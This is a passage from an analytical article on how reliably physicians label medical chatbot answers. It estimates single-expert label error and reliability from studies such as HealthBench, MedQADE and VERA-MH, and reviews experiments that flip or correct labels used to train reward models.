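Some of these disagreements may be because physicians judged questions outside their own field. The dataset's 111 physicians came from many specialties, most often surgery and internal medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign in the HealthBench data that physicians disagreed less within their specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician received, so their test could easily have missed an effect.

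### Judging against a reference answer

Agreement should be higher when the physicians can see the right answer. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, using MedQADE, a set of exam-style questions. Ten physicians, with the reference answers in front of them, marked five language models' answers to each of 200 questions as correct or incorrect. They had no joint training and did not discuss the answers.

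Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers on average, with a kappa of 0.61. A single physician agreed with the majority of the other nine on 88.3% of the answers. The rest of the disagreement is probably about how close an answer has to be to count as correct. The instructions told physicians to mark an answer incorrect if it was too vague or left out necessary information, and both are matters of degree.

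Raw agreement also depended on the quality of the model. It was 89.1% for the weakest model, which answered 17.8% of the full question set correctly, and 80.1% for the strongest, which answered 66.0% correctly. Physicians agree more easily when the answers are mostly wrong, so agreement measured on an old model may overstate agreement on a newer one.

The MedQADE physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, and the agreement figures exclude these abstentions. A developer who requires a label for every answer will collect guesses from physicians who would otherwise abstain. Physicians also did not agree well on which questions were hard, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 for their difficulty ratings.

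To reward each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer, some developers train a process reward model, which needs labels for individual steps. For *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), software inserted errors into chains of medical reasoning, and physicians from leading Chinese hospitals checked which steps were wrong. Two physicians independently checked 1,000 of the chains and agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69.

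This is the highest kappa among the studies of AI answers discussed so far, but it probably overstates how well the physicians would agree unaided. Both saw the same labels proposed by the software, and the researchers kept each label unless a physician corrected it, so two physicians who accepted every label without reading the steps would have agreed perfectly.

Agreement varies even more between tasks with longer rubrics. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers by clinicians and language models in seven earlier studies. The team published most of the collection as GRAND-ROUNDS and used it to train a judge model. For each task, the table gives the share of answers on which two physicians agreed.

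| Task | Scoring | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning on landmark cases | 19-point rubric | 67% |
| Quality of consultation notes | 10-point rubric | 77% |
| Diagnosis of emergency patients | 0 to 5 | 88% |
| Diagnosis of difficult published cases | 0 to 5 | 92% |
| Decisions on managing patients | Points for each question, added up by case | 95% |

Buckley and colleagues defined agreement more loosely than the other studies did. On the scale from 0 to 5, they counted two scores as agreeing if they were no more than one point apart. On the other scales, they allowed a difference of 10% of the maximum. A score of 5 for diagnosis means that the correct disease is on the list, so physicians who gave a 5 and a 4 may have disagreed about whether the model found the disease. For the management decisions, they added up a case's scores before comparing physicians, so a harsh mark on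 one question could cancel a lenient mark on another. A reward based on the exact scores would contain more disagreement than the table suggests.

### Choosing between two defensible treatments

Some medical questions have no single right answer because the best choice depends on what the patient or doctor values. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 such cases with the help of a language model, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. In one, a psychiatric emergency, the doctor has to decide whether to hold a patient involuntarily.

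When 25 physicians chose between two recommendations for each of 50 cases, their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.24. In 24 of the cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes. Physicians had reviewed the cases beforehand and kept those with a real conflict, so the result does not show how often doctors disagree about ordinary advice.

The researchers also asked eight physicians to tag whether each option promoted, violated or was neutral towards four values: respecting the patient's wishes, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and fairness. The physicians did not see the original tags. Any two physicians gave the same tag 59% of the time. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician had chosen "neutral". The remaining disagreements, only about 7% of all pairs of tags, were between "promoted" and "violated".

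The physicians often disagreed about whether a value mattered in a case, but rarely about which option it favoured. More careful labelling might resolve some of the disagreement about which values mattered, but it would not make physicians choose the same treatment. When they choose differently, a single-expert label records one physician's priorities. Language models do not reproduce this split between physicians. In 82% of the cases, the typical model in the study gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten.

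### Two studies of mental health answers

Two studies published in 2026 reached very different results on whether clinicians can agree about the safety of mental health chatbots.

Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models. The researchers had written the users' messages, which covered problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The psychiatrists rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including the severity of possible harm, empathy, and how clearly the answer stated the limits of the AI's role. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising.

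The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 for the AI's limits to 0.30 for active listening, so at most 30% of the variation in one psychiatrist's ratings reflected real differences between answers. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.22–0.56.

Disagreement was high for answers to users who were suicidal or harming themselves. The average distance from the mean rating was 0.60 points for suicide and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The researchers also report 0.60 for hallucinations, although they describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement. The 0.14-point difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

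*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a rubric that the mental health company Spring Health developed to assess how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Language models played users with different levels of risk in 90 conversations with chatbots. Six of the company's clinicians rated the conversations, with three rating each one. All three gave the same label in 74.7% of the 450 judgements, and two of the three agreed in nearly all the others. On average, any two clinicians rating the same conversation disagreed on 17% of judgements.

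| | Psychiatrists | VERA-MH clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 3, all rating every answer | 6, with 3 per conversation |
| Material | 360 single answers on many problems | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns on suicide risk |
| Scales | Eight, from 1 to 5 | Five, each with three grades and "not relevant" |
| Preparation | 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
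| Krippendorff's alpha, all scales together | 0.15 | 0.77 |

Even the VERA-MH clinicians sometimes disagreed sharply. The most common disagreement, which made up 27.5% of the total, was between the best grade, "best practice", and the worst, "high potential for harm". Under the rubric, a single harmful behaviour is enough for the worst grade, so two clinicians who differ on one item can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

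### Why the two groups agreed so differently

The "not relevant" label could have inflated the VERA-MH result. If a clinician saw no sign of suicide risk in a conversation, the form automatically marked four of the five scales as not relevant, so two clinicians who both saw no risk also agreed on those four. Bentley recalculated alpha without the four scales for every conversation in which this had happened. She also calculated a version that excluded "not relevant" ratings and weighted each disagreement by its size. Alpha stayed between 0.76 and 0.81, so the automatic labels do not explain the difference.

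The feedback during the study doesn't explain it either. Alpha was already 0.81 for the first 30 conversations, before the clinicians received any feedback, and 0.77 by the end. Their initial training may have helped, but the psychiatrists had a training session too, and neither study compared trained with untrained raters. In MedQADE, physicians without any joint training reached a kappa of 0.61, which suggests training matters less when the question is narrow.

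Raters have more chances to differ on a five-grade scale than on a three-grade one. This probably explains some of the psychiatrists' disagreement, since on most scales the averages of the strictest and most lenient psychiatrists were only 0.4 to 0.7 points apart. But it cannot explain their largest disagreement, on the scale for the AI's limits, where one psychiatrist averaged 3.8 and another 2.1, a gap that merging neighbouring grades would not close.

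The psychiatrists' ratings also varied less than those of the VERA-MH clinicians, who rated 31% of answers "best practice", 34% in the middle and 24% "high potential for harm". The psychiatrists gave high marks to most answers, especially on harm, where one of them averaged over 4.7 out of 5. When most answers get similar ratings, even small disagreements produce a low intraclass correlation, just as a rare label produces a low kappa. The psychiatrists' figure of 0.19 for severity of harm therefore means that their ratings carried little information about which answers were more harmful, which is what a reward model has to learn, but not that they often disagreed about whether an answer was dangerous.

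A bigger difference is what the raters had to judge. Many of the 30 items on VERA-MH's form covered things the chatbot either did or did not do, such as asking the user at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrists had to make finer judgements. On their empathy scale, an answer gets a 4 for several validating statements and a 5 for conveying "deep understanding and compassion".

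The clinicians' shared employer is harder to rule out. All six worked for Spring Health, so they may have learned the same rules for handling suicidal patients. The VERA-MH study, whose authors also work for the company and hold equity in it, acknowledges that the shared employer could have raised agreement. Jafari and colleagues, by contrast, chose psychiatrists with different specialties and approaches.

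One result suggests that the clinicians' shared employer is not the main reason they agreed. Bentley gave the same form, without the clinicians' training, to four language models from three other companies. The models' labels agreed with the clinicians' majority (alpha 0.77 to 0.82) about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. The form alone seems to give a rater most of what is needed to reach the same labels. But Spring Health wrote the form and may have built its own practices into it. Only a test with clinicians from elsewhere could show whether they would accept its rules.

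### Measurement error or different clinical philosophies

Jafari and colleagues argue that better scales would not have made their psychiatrists agree. They interviewed each one after the ratings and found three different approaches. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and was lenient with safe but unhelpful answers. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a cold, generic answer as a failure even if it was safe. Psychiatrist C focused on the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually cannot know.

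Their ratings differed systematically, as this explanation predicts. A gave a higher rating than C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%. The pattern was clearest in the ratings for the AI's limits, where C gave 92% of the answers a 2. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A rated 4. C explained in the interview that a high mark required the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A required only that the chatbot suggest professional help and not claim to offer therapy.

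On this reading, an average of A's and C's ratings is a compromise that neither would defend, and more training might only teach the psychiatrists to conform. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) quotes Nina Vasan, one of the researchers, calling the disagreement "structural". It also describes a conference poll in which more than 100 psychiatrists split almost evenly when rating safety, empathy and correctness. The poll makes it less likely that the three psychiatrists were unusual, but it was informal and does not show why the audience disagreed.

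The wording of the scales may also explain the disagreement. On the scale for the AI's limits, a 4 requires a "clear role statement" and a recommendation to seek professional care where needed. A 2 describes an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. Many answers could fall between the two, such as one in which a chatbot recommends a therapist, makes no diagnosis and never mentions that it is an AI. Two psychiatrists with the same philosophy could reasonably give that answer a 2 and a 4.

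The direction of the harm scales is also unclear. Jafari and colleagues write that higher scores mean more harm, and they take C's high scores to mean that C saw the answers as both more dangerous and less helpful. But in the printed rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C followed the rubric, C was the most lenient of the three on harm and the strictest overall, which does not fit the researchers' account. If C reversed the scale, the disagreement about harm is partly a scoring mistake.

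Alpha for the AI's limits was −0.20, and the researchers infer that when one psychiatrist gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones. Alpha can also fall below zero when raters use different parts of the scale, even if they rank the answers in the same order. The intraclass correlation for the same ratings was slightly positive, which fits a difference in strictness better than opposite rankings but does not settle the question. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study also could not measure how much of the remaining disagreement was occasion noise.

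Both explanations are probably partly right. The ambiguous wording let A and C apply different rules without noticing, and the interviews suggest they would have preferred different rules anyway. A developer could separate the two explanations by first asking whether an answer says it comes from an AI, and then asking how many points it should lose if it doesn't. A and C would almost certainly agree on the first question, which is factual, but they might still disagree on the second, which depends on their values.

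The VERA-MH rubric settles that second question in advance. A chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI gets the middle grade, "suboptimal but low potential for harm", whatever the clinician thinks of the omission. Part of the clinicians' high agreement comes from decisions like this one. A developer who trains a model on such labels gets a more consistent reward, but it reflects the values of the people who wrote the rubric.

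## From a disagreement rate to the error in one label

A developer who has one physician's label for each case needs to know how often that label is wrong. The rate at which two physicians disagree doesn't give this directly. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so half of the labels in those pairs are wrong. The disagreement rate also misses errors when both physicians give the same wrong answer.

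Most chatbot answers cannot be checked against a biopsy or later outcome. A workable substitute for the right answer is the one most members of a very large panel of similar physicians would choose. "Label error" below means the share of single labels that differ from that choice. The conversions are original calculations from published figures and are not reported in the papers.

### Equal difficulty

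In the dataset of Lyu and colleagues, three physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the answer pairs, which gives a pairwise disagreement rate between physicians of 0.448 × 2/3, or about 30%.

Suppose that every pair of answers is equally hard to judge, so that the same share of physicians, q, would choose the minority answer each time. Two physicians disagree when one of them chooses the majority answer and the other chooses the minority answer, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). Setting this equal to the observed rate gives q:

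$$2q(1-q) = 0.299 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2\times 0.299}}{2} \approx 0.18$$

One physician's label would therefore differ from the panel's choice on about 18% of the pairs.

A majority vote of three physicians is wrong only when at least two of them choose the minority answer, which has a probability of 3q²(1 − q) + q³, or about 9%. If all cases were equally difficult, a developer could halve the label error by paying for two more physicians per case.

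### Even splits

The same figures also fit a very different explanation. Suppose all physicians would agree on 40% of the pairs, and a large panel would split evenly on the other 60%. Each physician's choice on one of these borderline pairs is then like a coin toss, and three tosses come out the same a quarter of the time. Three physicians would be unanimous on 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 55%, of the pairs, which again matches the published result.

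On a borderline case, one physician's label has a 50% chance of differing from the panel's slim majority. Borderline cases make up 60% of the dataset, so the overall label error is 0.60 × 0.5, or 30%. A majority vote of three physicians also has a 50% chance of differing from the panel on these cases, so voting doesn't reduce the error. These labels are more arbitrary than wrong, because the panel is almost evenly split.

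| | Equal difficulty | Even splits |
|---|---|---|
| Three physicians all agree | 55% | 55% |
| Four physicians all agree | 45% | 48% |
| Ten physicians all agree | 13% | 40% |
| Ten physicians split 5–5 or 6–4 | 9% | 39% |
| Error in one physician's label | 18% | 30% |
| Error in a vote of three | 9% | 30% |

These two explanations give the lowest and highest label error possible for a fixed disagreement rate. If a minority fraction m of physicians would disagree with the majority on a case, one physician's label is wrong with probability m, and two physicians disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). Label error is lowest when m is the same for every case and highest when m is always either zero or one half. Any other mix of easy and hard cases gives an error between 18% and 30% for one physician's label, and between 9% and 30% for a vote of three. The calculation assumes that the physicians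 judge independently and that each case goes to a random selection of them.

Labelling more cases with three physicians each would not narrow these ranges. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) covers the general problem, in which each of many cases has its own hidden probability of a "yes" and researchers see only a few answers per case. It proves that t answers per case reveal only the first t moments of these probabilities, meaning their average, the average of their squares, and so on up to the power t. Equal difficulty and even splits have the same first three moments and differ in the fourth, so three answers per case cannot distinguish them.

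Having many cases still helps up to a point. Tian and colleagues give the example of tossing each of many coins twice. If a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter tails twice, and half once each way, nearly all the coins must be fair. Similarly, the three physicians agreed unanimously on 55.2% of the answer pairs, so the pairs can't all be borderline. If they were, the physicians would have agreed on only 25% of them.

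A fourth physician's ratings would separate the two extremes, but only by three percentage points, and many intermediate mixes would fit four ratings equally well. Tian and colleagues also proved that with t answers per case, any method of estimating the spread of probabilities can be off by more than 1/(4t) on average, no matter how many cases there are. This bound is about 8 percentage points with three answers per case and 2.5 points with ten.

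### Ten judgements of each answer

MedQADE, the set of German exam-style questions, can be used to test the two explanations because ten physicians marked the same answers. Any two of them agreed on 84.1% of the answers. If all the answers were equally hard to mark, one physician should have agreed with the majority of the other nine about 91% of the time. If the physicians were unanimous on some answers and evenly split on the rest, that figure should have been about 84%.

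Philipp and colleagues measured 88.3% (95% confidence interval 86.7% to 89.8%), so neither extreme fits, though the result is a little closer to equal difficulty. Some answers must have been much harder to mark than others, but answers that experts mark at random cannot account for most of the disagreement.

If the comparisons in Lyu and colleagues' dataset had a similar mix, one physician's label would be wrong about 23% of the time. This is only a guess, because the physicians in that dataset had no reference answer and were choosing between two answers instead of grading one. A developer could measure the rate by asking ten physicians to label a few hundred of the cases.

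The same method puts HealthBench's label error between 13% and 22%, given its pairwise disagreement rate of 22%. The low end assumes that all cases are equally difficult, and the high end assumes that all disagreement comes from cases on which experts split evenly. Most cases have only two judgements, so the data cannot narrow the range much.

Difficulty clearly varies in HealthBench, however. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement on 1.9% of cases in the group with the highest pass rates and 38.5% in the group with pass rates below one half. Part of this gap is automatic, because they calculated the pass rates from the same judgements, and when nearly all the judgements are "yes", few cases can contain a disagreement. The gap narrowed but did not disappear when they left each case's own judgements out of the pass rate.

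### A kappa that is too high

The estimates for the dataset of Lyu and colleagues assume that the physicians had only two options, but the published kappa of 0.47 is higher than the roughly 0.40 that two options would allow. The kappas for individual pairs of physicians, 0.42 to 0.51, are also too high. Two options could produce them only if the physicians had opposite biases, for example if one tended to choose the answer shown first and another the second.

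If physicians could also call a tie and did so for about 7% of the pairs, chance agreement would fall to 44% and kappa would rise to 0.47. But then some pairs would probably have received one vote for each answer and one for a tie, whereas the paper describes every non-unanimous result as a two-to-one split. Alternatively, the physicians may have graded the strength of their preference and the researchers may have used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement.

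The labelling form would settle the question, but Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) didn't publish it. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies their paper, they answer "no" when asked whether they reported the full instructions to annotators. The uncertainty has little effect on the estimates of label error. If minority choices were divided equally between two other options, the lower limit would fall from 18% to 17%, and the upper limit would stay at 30%.

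The checklist also describes the annotators as internal employees. As with the VERA-MH clinicians, working for the same employer may have made them agree more often. If so, all of these estimates are too low for physicians in general.

### The reliability of one HealthBench label

A developer can calculate reliability, the intraclass correlation applied to yes-or-no labels, from the pass rate and the pairwise disagreement rate. Unlike label error, reliability does not depend on an unknown mix of easy and hard cases.

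If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, HealthBench's pass rate of 77% gives the labels a variance of 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177. Disagreement accounts for 0.11 of this, and the rest, 0.067, reflects real differences between cases. One label's reliability is therefore 0.067/0.177, or about 0.38, which is also the kappa for two interchangeable physicians.

Physicians agree 78% of the time mostly because most answers meet most criteria, which is why the reliability is only 0.38. A second physician disagrees with 14% of the first physician's "met" labels (0.11/0.77) but with 48% of the "not met" labels (0.11/0.23). A developer with single-expert labels can therefore hardly tell a real failure from one physician's opinion, and a reward model needs examples of real failures to learn what to avoid.

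More physicians per case make the average label more reliable. The standard way to predict the gain is the Spearman-Brown formula, where R is the reliability of one label and k is the number of physicians:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

| Physicians per case | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

If two separate groups of five physicians judged the same cases, the correlation between the groups' averages would be about 0.75. Adding a second physician raises reliability the most, by 0.17, while the fourth and fifth together add 0.10.

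The formula applies to the average of the physicians' labels, not to their vote, so this steady improvement is compatible with the even-splits explanation, in which voting does not help. If five physicians judge a borderline case, three might say "met" and two "not met". A vote turns this into "met" and discards the evidence that the case is close, which the average, 0.6, keeps. A developer who trains on averages will benefit from more physicians under either explanation, but one who trains on votes will benefit much less if many cases are borderline.

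The formula also assumes that physicians' deviations are independent from case to case. If the same few physicians label many cases, their habits produce related errors, and comparing two models requires more raters than the formula suggests. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimates how many raters per item such comparisons need. For one error measure, the best number for the DICES dataset rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation accounted for how each rater behaved across items. For a dataset of toxicity ratings, it rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters handled separate batches. Those raters judged offensive or unsafe language, so the exact numbers may not apply to physicians.

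### Real differences inside the "case-level residual"

The reliability calculation also corrects Borgohain and Mariathas's published breakdown of the variation in HealthBench. They attribute 81.8% of the variation, which they call the "case-level residual", to noise, but this share also includes real differences in quality between answers judged on the same criterion.

The pairwise disagreement rate separates the noise in the residual from the real differences between answers. Disagreement makes up about 61% of the total variation (0.11 out of 0.181). Differences in physicians' strictness account for 2.4 points of that, so noise in the residual makes up about 58%. The rest of the residual, about 23% of the total variation, is real differences between answers. Together with the differences between criteria (15.8%), real differences make up about 39% of the variation, which agrees with the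 reliability of 0.38.

The correction matters to a developer who wants to know whether single-expert labels contain anything to learn. On the corrected reading, more than a quarter of the residual is information about the answer, whereas the published reading implies that a label contains almost no information about the answer beyond the criterion the physician applied.

Borgohain and Mariathas also tried adding a term for physicians' personal readings of particular criteria. This term accounted for roughly 8% of the total variation, about half of what they had previously attributed to criteria. For example, a physician who always wants more detail before accepting that an answer "gives clear next steps" would contribute pattern noise to this term. In this version of the model, strictness and personal readings of the criteria explain about a sixth of all disagreement. Total disagreement stays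 at 61%, because that figure comes directly from pairs of judgements, not from the model.

The remaining five sixths may come from more specific habits or from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the residual, which would be about a quarter to a half of all disagreement. They base this on the pathologists who repeated only 53% of their own atypia diagnoses. The estimate is weak because those pathologists were least consistent on atypia, and because reading a slide is a different task from judging a chatbot's answer.

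### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Label errors also distort a finished model's test scores. Suppose a model always gives the answer a large panel would choose. If 18% of the single-expert labels used to test it are wrong, the model will match only 82% of them. Under the even-splits explanation, the same answers would match 70%.

Label errors lower an imperfect model's measured accuracy less than a perfect model's, because a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question sometimes matches a wrong label. If a is the model's true accuracy, e is the label error rate, and the two kinds of error are independent, the measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

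| True accuracy | Measured against one physician (18% label error) | Measured against a vote of three (9% label error) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 91% |
| 90% | 76% | 83% |
| 80% | 69% | 75% |

Label error therefore makes models look more alike. A true gap of ten points appears as 6.4 points when the labels come from one physician, so a developer needs more test cases to detect it.

Even small label errors can matter when a test must meet a high standard. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated a diagnostic test on 100 patients with a disease and 100 without it. When they randomly changed 5% of the reference diagnoses, the test appeared to detect 92.9% of sick patients instead of 97.0%, and to clear 79.4% of healthy patients instead of 85.0%. They conclude that under such conditions even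 a perfect test could hardly meet a requirement to detect 99% of sick patients.

A model can also score above the ceiling if it reproduces the errors in the labels. McHugh and colleagues note that a bias shared by a test and its reference standard can inflate the test's measured performance, although they consider this rare. The risk is greater when a developer trains and tests a model on one expert's labels, because the model can copy that expert's habits.

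Comparing experts with each other doesn't reveal a mistake they all make. McHugh and colleagues give the example of clinicians who can see earlier diagnoses of the same patient and are drawn towards them. Their agreement would rise, and every estimate of label error based on that agreement would fall, even if the first diagnosis was wrong.

The ceiling also affects how to interpret the score of GPT-4.1, HealthBench's automatic marker. OpenAI measured it with macro F1, which averages a score for identifying criteria that physicians marked as met and a score for identifying those they marked as not met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and Borgohain and Mariathas argue that physicians' disagreement limits this score. A marker that always gave a large panel's answer would score about 0.79 if all cases were equally difficult, but only about 0.69 if the disagreement came from even splits. GPT-4.1 could therefore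 already be near the highest score possible with these labels, or it could have substantial room to improve. The comparison is rough because the calculation pools all of HealthBench's themes, and physicians agree more on some than on others.

Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, address this limit for medical AI. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the paper shows that when experts can reproduce only 70% of their reference labels, a model's agreement with the labels can range from 40% to 100%. Counting gives the same range. Suppose a model and a second set of labels each match 70% of a first set. The model matches the second set perfectly if both differ from the first on the same cases, but matches only 40% of it if they differ on separate cases.

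Researchers can correct a score for label error if they know how often the reference standard is wrong. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives formulas for this. Suppose an expert labels 180 of 1,000 chatbot answers unsafe, and she correctly identifies 90% of unsafe answers and 90% of safe ones. Sherwin's formula gives 100 truly unsafe answers. The expert would have found 90 of them and mislabelled 90 of the 900 safe answers as unsafe.

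The correction is very sensitive to the assumed accuracy. If the expert is right 85% of the time instead of 90%, the same 180 labels imply only 43 unsafe answers. A developer with one label per case has no data to estimate the expert's accuracy, and even three labels per case narrowed the error only to between 18% and 30%.

Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers change how they describe the number rather than correct it. In their view, a reference standard should be either a widely accepted gold standard or a substitute that correlates closely with patient outcomes. Researchers who have neither should report agreement with a comparison method instead of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Under that rule, a developer could say that a model matched one physician's labels on 82% of cases, but not that it was 82% accurate.

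## Experiments that corrupt or correct the labels

One physician comparing two answers mislabels an estimated 18% to 30% of pairs, but a model trained on those labels can have a lower error rate because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of cases. To measure the harm that remains, researchers deliberately flip labels or correct faulty ones, then train otherwise identical models on the original and altered labels.

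### What random flips do to a reward

Suppose a share p of physicians prefer answer A to answer B, and a software fault reverses each recorded choice with probability e. The share of records that favour A is then

$$p_{observed} = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p$$

With e = 0.18, the observed share lies between 18% and 82%. A reward model that fits these shares with the Bradley-Terry formula learns reward differences that are smaller than the true ones.

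| True lead of answer A | True share preferring A | Observed share with 18% flips | Learned lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 73% | 65% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 74% | 1.07 |
| 4 | 98% | 81% | 1.44 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 82% | 1.52 |

Even if every physician prefers A, its learned lead cannot exceed log(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5. The answers stay in the correct order as long as e is below 50%, because a larger true share always gives a larger observed share. When e is 50%, every pair appears tied.

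Large leads shrink more than small ones. If A is good advice, B is mediocre and C is dangerous, A's true lead might be 2 over B and 4 over C. The learned leads would be 1.07 and 1.44, so C would look only slightly worse than B. The learned leads would also be inconsistent. B's true lead over C is 2, so its learned lead would be 1.07 as well, and A's lead over C should then be 2.14 rather than 1.44. No set of three scores can reproduce all three learned leads, so the reward model can only approximate them.

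Random flips also make each label less informative. If a fraction e of the labels is flipped, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons to detect a slight preference, or 2.4 times as many at 18% flips and 6.3 times as many at 30%. Smaller leads also give more weight to the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, although the developer can reduce the penalty to compensate.

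### Flipping labels in a general dataset

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested these effects on HH-RLHF, a public, non-medical dataset with 160,800 training comparisons of chatbot answers. Wu reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random and trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. All the models then scored the same 8,552 test pairs, whose labels Wu left unchanged.

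Wu measured the reward signal as the preferred answer's average lead over the rejected one. This lead halved when 16.3% of the labels were corrupted in the small model and 32.6% in the larger one. The small model's figure is close to the formula's prediction that a true lead of 2 halves at about 20% flips. The larger model kept more of its lead than the formula predicts, since 25% flips should at least halve any lead. Wu tested no rate between 30% and 50%, so the 32.6% figure depends partly on the curve fitted to the results.

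Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, barely changed at low corruption rates. In the small model it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where it was no better than chance. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it reflects little of the shrinkage.

The small model's rankings also changed more than its accuracy did. At 10% corruption, it ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on unflipped labels. About 6% of the pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs. Models trained on corrupted labels also relied more on answer length. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% corruption, so a developer who used such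 a model would partly be rewarding long answers.

To test whether this would affect a chatbot, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. Wu then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the unflipped labels. Selection became less useful as corruption increased. At 50% it was no better than picking at random, which is expected because labels flipped half the time contain no information. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with the number of answers, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Wu did not use the corrupted rewards to train a language model. Such training could exploit the rewards' errors more than selection does.

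The unflipped labels also contained errors. Researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of HH-RLHF comparisons, and Wu infers from this that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong. That estimate looks too low, because the conversion used for physicians' labels gives an error of at least 24% when two people disagree 37% of the time. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic error detector on the dataset in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, and it flagged 39% of the labels. Wu's corruption rates therefore add to a substantial and uncertain amount of existing error, so a developer cannot compare them directly with a physician's total error.

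### Errors on close pairs

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the labels of the pairs with the largest differences in reward left most of the signal intact, but flipping those with the smallest differences nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the small model ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the original model, almost as many as after flipping half of all labels at random (44%).

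Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply most of the learning signal. Once a reward model scores the right answer 4 points above the other, that pair has almost no further effect on training, whereas a pair with equal scores still has a strong effect. This explanation is incomplete, because a clear pair with a flipped label has the strongest effect.

The result matters for medicine because experts disagree mostly on borderline cases, so most errors in single-expert labels will fall there. But Wu's test is harsher than ordinary disagreement because it reversed every close pair, which teaches the model the opposite of what people preferred. When experts split evenly, labels from randomly chosen experts add little information, but they don't consistently teach the wrong order. A single expert with a fixed habit could come closer to Wu's test by reversing all close pairs of one kind.

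Errors on close pairs may also affect the finished chatbot's answers less than they affect the reward model's accuracy. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, compared two ways of sampling comparisons for training. The model ranked held-out pairs more accurately when every comparison appeared equally often, but it wrote better answers when strong preferences appeared more often than weak ones. This suggests that a developer could give borderline pairs less weight without making the answers worse, though the result may not hold for physicians' labels because the study's preference labels came from language models.

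Asking experts to explain their choices may not catch wrong labels. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 online workers chose between pairs of answers and then justified some of their choices. For 200 of these justifications, the website presented the rejected answer as the chosen one, and the workers noticed only 9% of the time. Physicians judging medical answers might notice more often, but Wu did not test them.

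### Correcting a medical benchmark

An experiment on MedCalc-Bench gives more direct evidence from medicine. The benchmark tests how well models calculate medical scores from patient notes, such as the risk of readmission to hospital. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked the benchmark's reference answers and estimated that at least 27% of those in the test set were wrong or impossible to calculate.

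These faulty labels were partly machine-made, so they were not one doctor's opinions. The benchmark's developers had used GPT-4 to extract facts from the notes, then calculated the scores with scripts. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently entered a patient's haemoglobin as albumin, giving a value no living person could have. Another question required a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low.

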